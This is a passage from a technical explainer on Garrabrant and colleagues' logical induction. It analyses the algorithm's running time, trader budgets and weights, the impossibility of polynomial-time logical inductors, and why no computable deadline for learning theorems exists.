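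The algorithm also repeats some work. The first 100 entries in the diagonal order use only 13 different programs, with various time limits. The algorithm could instead run each program once, up to its largest active limit, and record which of the smaller limits the program met.

### How large Cₙ can become

The number of budgeted copies can grow far faster than the traders' running time. In the notation that Garrabrant and colleagues define, a strategy can start from 2, square it repeatedly and order the resulting number of shares, and each squaring takes only one more line.

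A trader with a limit of n³ steps can easily write 100 such squarings on day 100. The result is 2^(2¹⁰⁰), a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. Cₙ has to be larger than this, and the construction makes a copy of every active trader for each whole-dollar budget up to Cₙ. Restricting the list to linear-time traders would only postpone the problem, because they can also write more squarings as the days pass.

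Even a trader that makes small trades can have this effect. Suppose a strategy calculates the same huge number v and orders v × 1/max(1, v) shares, which is exactly one share. The method for calculating Cₙ multiplies the upper bounds of the two factors, v and 1, so its bound on the order is still v shares. Writing the order as min(1, v) gives the same bound.

Limiting each trader to one share a day would solve this, provided that the calculation of Cₙ used this rule directly. No trader could then lose more than n dollars by day n, so a limit of n + 1 would be enough. On day 100 the construction would need about 10,000 copies. But, as explained earlier, the market might no longer be a logical inductor.

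The online post *bounded oracle induction* studies a similar restriction. Its traders can lose at most $1 a day, even if every share they buy turns out to be worthless and every share they sell is worth $1. A program must also be able to evaluate their strategies in polynomial time, not just write them down, which rules out numbers like 2^(2¹⁰⁰). The post reports that almost all the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs meet these conditions. Two proofs would need new traders, and the post conjectures that suitable ones exist. If they do, the restricted market would keep all the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove, though it might not meet their criterion.

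Another remedy keeps the criterion. Since the budgets don't have to include every whole number, suppose they are $2, $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before. About a hundred of them are enough to pass 2^(2¹⁰⁰). With weights of 1/2, 1/8, 1/64, 1/2,048 and so on, the copies of one trader risk $1 + 50 cents + 25 cents + ..., or $2 in total, the same as before. (The weights need a slight adjustment so that those of all the larger budgets add up to a fraction, as the notation requires.)

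The enormous number of copies comes from the choice of budgets, not from the list of traders. The strategies also contain numbers so large that just writing one out takes about 10³⁰ steps. This would be true even with a single trader, if its strategy used such numbers.

### Checking plausible worlds

The number of cases that Budgeter has to check can double with each new basic sentence, so it may be about a million for 20 sentences and 10³⁰ for 100. The number of cases grows even if a trader always trades the same few sentences, because newly released theorems add more basic sentences.

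Budgeter examines each trader separately, which reduces the number of cases it has to check. If 100 traders involve 20 basic sentences each, it checks 100 lists of about a million cases rather than one list of 2²⁰⁰⁰ cases. All the copies of one trader can also share one check, because the value of the original's holdings in a given world doesn't depend on the copy's budget.

However, the results make the combined trader's formula much longer. Each copy's multiplier is the smallest of the fractions that the plausible worlds allow, so it can contain a separate term for each world. MarketMaker then has to evaluate this formula at each list of prices it tries.

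### Searching for prices

MarketMaker has to set all the prices together, so the list adds more computation here. Suppose that on day 10 it only needs to try prices in steps of 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, about a tenth of a cent. If there is a single trader that uses five sentences, there are about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, combinations of prices to try. If there are ten traders that each use five sentences, and no two share a sentence, there are 50 sentences to price and about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, combinations.

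If no trader's orders linked these groups of sentences, MarketMaker could search each group separately, which would take only about ten times as long as searching one. But a complete list also includes traders whose orders for one sentence depend on the prices of many others.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, MarketMaker also tests each list of prices in every combination of truth values. One combination is enough, because an order gains the most when every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false.

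Steep strategies make the search even harder, even with one trader and one sentence. Suppose the trader buys v × (1 − 2p²) shares at price p, where v is again 2^(2¹⁰⁰). The order is zero when p is the square root of 1/2, but a tiny error in the price leaves a huge order, so MarketMaker must compute the price to about 4 × 10²⁹ decimal places. Repeatedly halving the price range would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and trying every price at that precision would take about 2^(2¹⁰⁰).

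The market program in *Bounded oracle induction* picks one trader at random instead of adding up all the traders. It tosses coins to choose a budget, with a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ for a budget of b dollars, and then draws a random world that fits what the trader bets on. The price of a sentence is the probability that it is true in the world drawn, so a single run has to simulate only one trader.

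The program can do this only by consulting a reflective oracle, restricted here to questions about programs with a time limit. It uses the oracle to find its own probabilities, check whether a trader is over budget, and tell whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If traders have t² steps on day t and the market considers 2t basic sentences, the questions concern programs that run for up to about t⁵ steps. The post therefore moves most of the computation into the oracle.

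### The total running time

The running time depends on both the order of the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries fractions, so Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "underspecified". Their proof only requires that the search eventually reach suitable prices. An unhelpful order could put any number of unsuitable prices first.

Researchers who have discussed the question expect that, with sensible choices, the running time will be more than exponential but still *primitive recursive*, meaning that a program can do the work using only loops whose number of repetitions it calculates before they start. This is a very loose limit, since it allows running times such as 2ⁿ, 2^(2ⁿ) and a tower of n 2s.

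As described, MarketMaker's search has no limit set in advance, because it continues until it finds suitable prices. But a program can work out from the combined trader's formula how fast the orders can change with the prices, and so how fine a set of prices it needs to try, which gives the search a known maximum length. The deductive process and the program that lists the traders must also be primitive recursive. The traders already are, since they run in polynomial time.

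### Why a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time

Better engineering could remove much of this computation, but no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. The proof uses the trader described earlier, which computes the day-n price of the sentence χₙ, "my price on day n is below 50 cents", and takes the winning side.

Suppose a program could compute the market's prices for day n in n³ steps. (The argument also works for any other power of n.) The trader first spends up to n² steps checking whether the deductive process has settled its last bet, and makes no new trade until a check succeeds. The whole procedure takes about n³ steps a day, so the trader is efficient.

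If the price is 30 cents, the trader buys a share, risking 30 cents to gain 70. If the price is 80 cents, it sells a share, risking 20 cents to gain 80. Each bet risks at most 50 cents to gain at least 50.

The deductive process eventually settles every bet, as long as it releases all the theorems of a theory such as Peano arithmetic. The price is the result of a finite calculation, so the theory can prove or refute χₙ. The trader may detect the settlement late, but the time limit on its checks grows every day, so some check eventually succeeds.

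The trader therefore exploits the market, because it makes infinitely many winning bets and its net loss never exceeds 50 cents. The actual construction avoids this because its prices take more than polynomial time to compute, so no efficient trader can compute them every day.

The same conclusion follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If an efficient program writes down one provable sentence per day, a logical inductor's price for each day's sentence must approach $1. If the market ran in polynomial time, an efficient program could write down χₙ on the days when it is true and "1+1=2" on all other days. Their prices would have to approach $1, but χₙ is true only when its price is below 50 cents, so it could be true on only finitely many days. The matching result for refutable sentences, whose prices must approach zero, shows that χₙ could be false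 on only finitely many days. Both can't hold, because χₙ is either true or false every day.

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, another online post, uses these sentences to compare two markets. The first is an ordinary logical inductor, which prices them near 50 cents. The second also resists exploitation by traders with enough time to compute the first market's prices. It therefore prices each sentence about the first market near $1 if the sentence is true and near zero if it is false.

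In the average of the two markets, the true sentences cost about 75 cents and the false ones about 25. An efficient trader can tell them apart from the average price alone. It buys the true ones at 75 cents and sells the false ones at 25, gaining about 25 cents each time the deductive process settles a bet. So the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor.

The argument about running time also applies to other classes of traders. For example, a market that withstands all exponential-time traders can't compute its prices in exponential time, because one of those traders could then compute them too.

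The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues describe has a running time close to the similar lower limit they prove for agents that make choices. For logical inductors, the known construction uses far more time than the proof requires. The proof requires only that the running time grow faster than any polynomial, so a running time of n^(log₂ n), about 10¹³ steps on day 100, would not contradict it. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how far one can reduce the running time, and how much more slowly a faster market would learn.

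## Why the market can take so long to learn

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their results hold only in the limit or with "poor convergence bounds". Part of the delay comes from their construction, in which most traders start late and have tiny weights. A designer could change the start times and the weights. But no logical inductor has a computable deadline for learning the theorems of arithmetic, whatever its list of traders and its weights.

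### Traders that start late

There are about a billion binary strings of fewer than 30 bits. If programs are listed from shortest to longest and trader k starts on day k, a trader with a 30-bit program starts around day one billion. A day is one round of the algorithm, and late rounds would take far longer than 24 hours to compute. Even at one round per real day, this trader would not start for about 2.7 million years.

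This count treats a program and its time limit as one text. Listing them separately and pairing them along the diagonals makes the wait much longer. The program at position one billion, paired with the third time limit, then comes at about position 5 × 10¹⁷.

A trader has no effect on prices before it starts. Cutting the list off after a trillion traders would therefore leave every price in the first trillion days unchanged, although the market would no longer be a logical inductor. One reply in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, is that the shortened list would still protect the market against every trader on it. For example, one suitable trader can bring the prices of a given sequence of theorems to within 10 cents of $1.

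One way to shorten the wait would be to start all programs of up to n bits by day n. A 30-bit trader would then start on day 30, but about two billion traders would be running by then, and their number would double every day.

### Turning gains into days

As shown earlier, a copy with weight w can never be more than 3/w dollars ahead. If it gains at least ε dollars on every day that the market makes a certain mistake, the market can make that mistake on at most 3/(w × ε) days.

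Garrabrant and colleagues use a suitable trader to prove that the price of every theorem approaches $1. Once the deductive process has released φ, the trader buys one share of it a day. While the price is 90 cents or less, each share gains at least 10 cents, and the trader risks nothing. At position 20, its copy with a $1 budget can gain at most about $6.3 million, so the mistake can last up to 63 million days. (Copies with larger budgets make the same trades here, and counting them too halves the figure.)

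The limit is much worse for a trader that buys before the proof appears. Suppose it buys a share at 90 cents on each of the 99 days before then. It is now down $89.10 in some plausible world, so only copies with budgets of $90 or more can still trade. The largest weight among those copies is 2⁻¹¹⁰, so the mistake could last about 4 × 10³⁴ days.

A trader that buys a hundredth of a share each day risks only 89.1 cents, so its $1 copy stays within its budget. It gains a tenth of a cent a day, and if it is also at position 20, its limit is about 6.3 billion days. Trading on a smaller scale therefore gives a far better guarantee than relying on a larger budget. Budget weights that fall more slowly also help. Weights of 1/(b(b+1)(b+2)) reduce the limit for the $90 copy to about 10¹³ days.

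### How much depends on the weights

At position 20, trader weights of 1/(k(k+1)) cut the limit on gains from about $6.3 million to $2,520. The table shows how many days a 10-cent mistake can last if the trader's $1 copy profits from it:

| Trader's position | Trader weight 2⁻ᵏ | Trader weight 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 480 | 720 |
| 10 | about 61,000 | 6,600 |
| 20 | about 63 million | 25,200 |
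| 30 | about 64 billion | 55,800 |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10³⁰² | about 60 million |

Traders 2, 3 and 4 do slightly worse with the slower-falling weights, and every trader from position 5 on does better.

The difference is even larger for a 20-bit program, which comes near position one million in a list ordered by length. The halving weights give it a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000), so the limit on its gains is a dollar amount with about 301,000 digits. The other weights give it about 2⁻⁴⁰, for a limit of about $6 trillion. The trader starts around day one million in both cases, because its weight doesn't affect its starting day.

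No choice of weights can give every trader a large weight. The trader weights add up to 1 and there are about a million 20-bit programs, so if these programs are weighted equally, each gets at most 2⁻²⁰. A 10-cent mistake can then last 63 million days, the same as for the trader at position 20 under the halving weights. Traders that reinvest their winnings are still the best remedy, because they reach any of these limits far sooner.

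### Why these limits are not predictions

For the mistake to last 63 million days, other traders would have to keep selling as much of φ as trader 20 buys, and lose almost all their money to trader 20 alone. If trader 3 also buys a share of φ every day, its own limit ends the mistake within 480 days. So a trader far down the list matters only for patterns that no earlier trader exploits.

If nobody sells φ, the market learns almost at once, as in the earlier example without a rival. On the day trader k starts, MarketMaker's tolerance in dollars equals the total weight of the trader's copies, 2⁻ᵏ. Ten days later the price of φ must be at least 99.9 cents. This holds for every k, even when the weight is 2^(−1,000,000).

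### Limits on mistakes instead of dates

A limit on gains restricts how many costly mistakes the market can make, but not when it makes them. A rival with a large weight could do nothing for a trillion days and then start selling the theorem φ, which would pull down its price after it had long been almost $1.

In the forum discussion, Kosoy states a similar limit for the gamblers in the paper on incomplete models and compares it to a bound on the number of mistakes in online learning. The limit follows from the existing proof by keeping track of the finite terms. Kosoy also expects a limit on the total distance between the forecasts and the range that a correct partial model allows.

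Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a limit on total error in a related setting. The predictor is a version of Solomonoff's mixture in which programs can consult a reflective oracle. Take the earlier pattern in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and a rule that predicts only those bits. The proof has three steps:

1. Build a second predictor that follows the rule on even-numbered bits and copies the mixture's own forecasts for the rest.
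2. Show that the oracle allows the mixture to include this second predictor.
3. Apply the usual Bayesian bound, so that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the second predictor's by at most the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus a constant.

The two predictors agree on the odd-numbered bits, so all the difference comes from the bits that the rule predicts. If the bound is 20 bits and the rule is always right, the mixture gives the correct even-numbered bit a probability of 90 per cent or less at most 131 times. This is far better than the limit of 63 million days. However, no program can compute the oracle, so the result does not give a learning rate for logical inductors.

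There is also no single day after which every trader's gains are small. A contributor to the forum discussion points out that a trader can have hard-to-compute facts written into its program. For example, suppose 1,000 sentences each give a different value for the same three digits of π, which are too far along for anyone to have computed. If the market prices the sentences equally because it has no way to distinguish them, each costs about 0.1 cents. A trader with the right answer built in can then turn $1 into about $1,000. There are always later digits to use in the same way, so each trader needs its own limit.

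### Why no program can compute a deadline

The remaining cause of slow learning affects every logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the theory is strong enough to describe computations, as Peano arithmetic is, no program can compute a bound on how long the market takes to learn each provable sentence. Such a program would take any sentence φ and margin ε and return a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε dollars, though it could return any day if φ is unprovable.

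The proof assumes that a program can compute f and uses it to decide whether any given sentence φ is provable:

1. Search for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. At the same time, go through all whole numbers c and all days n later than f(φ, 1/c). If the price of φ on such a day is 1 − 1/c dollars or less, answer "not provable".
3. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. The second never does, because f guarantees a higher price on all those days.
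4. If φ is not provable, the first search never succeeds. But a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so for some large enough c, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/c and the second search succeeds.

For instance, suppose f guarantees that if φ is provable, its price stays above 90 cents after day 5,000. If the price on day 5,001 is 72 cents, φ can't be provable. If a program could compute f, this procedure would always correctly decide whether a sentence is provable. No program can do that for such a theory, so no program can compute f.

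The argument uses only the fact that the market is a computable logical inductor, so it applies regardless of the list of traders, their weights or the time needed to set prices. Better choices of these can speed up learning for many sentences, but for any deadline that a program can compute, the market will learn some theorem too late.

The difficulty is to bring the prices of theorems close to $1 without doing the same for sentences that have no proof. A market that priced every sentence at $1 from the start would meet any deadline for theorems, but it would not be a logical inductor, because a trader could keep selling it refuted sentences at $1.

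The result is compatible with the limit of 63 million days because that limit counts only the days after the deductive process has released φ. As the discussion of budgets showed, no program can calculate how long that release may take. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, relates such waits to the Busy Beaver problem, the problem of finding the longest running time of any program of a given length that eventually stops. This time is finite for each length, but it grows too fast for any program to compute an upper bound.

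According to a related argument in the forum discussion, no program can tell, for every sentence of arithmetic, how long to run the market to know its final price to within 25 cents. With such a program, provable sentences would get estimates of at least 75 cents and refutable ones at most 25. The program could then sort all sentences into two groups, one containing every provable sentence and the other every refutable one. No program can do this for arithmetic, even if it may put the undecidable sentences in either group.

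### Running time and speed of learning

Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the trade-off between how long it takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to settle.

The number of days a market takes to learn can be a misleading measure of its speed. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* describes a market made by skipping days of an original market. The new market's fifth price list is the original's list for day 2³², or about 4.3 billion, so a mistake that lasts for the original's first 63 million days is over by day 5 of the new market. But skipping days saves no computation, so the new market learns no faster for a given amount of computation.

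Contributors to the forum discussion disagree about how much the lack of a deadline matters. One argues that it is more serious than the usual gap between theory and practice. A slow algorithm gives some hope of a faster one, but here a computable guarantee of accurate final probabilities is impossible. Results about patterns that hold before prices settle do not remove the worry, because they too guarantee the patterns only "eventually". Others reply that much of theoretical computer science concerns behavior in the limit, and that logical induction was meant to show that certain goals are achievable at all. They add that Bayesian methods also learn slowly when the correct hypothesis has a small prior weight, and that no method can distinguish two models before their predictions differ.

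The objection is right about guarantees that cover every sentence, but it does not rule out useful guarantees for narrower classes. Suppose we know that every theorem in some class has a proof of at most a million characters, and the deductive process releases all theorems with proofs of up to n characters by day n. Then it will have released every theorem in the class by day one million. From that day on, the limits on gains restrict the total amount by which the market can underprice each theorem.
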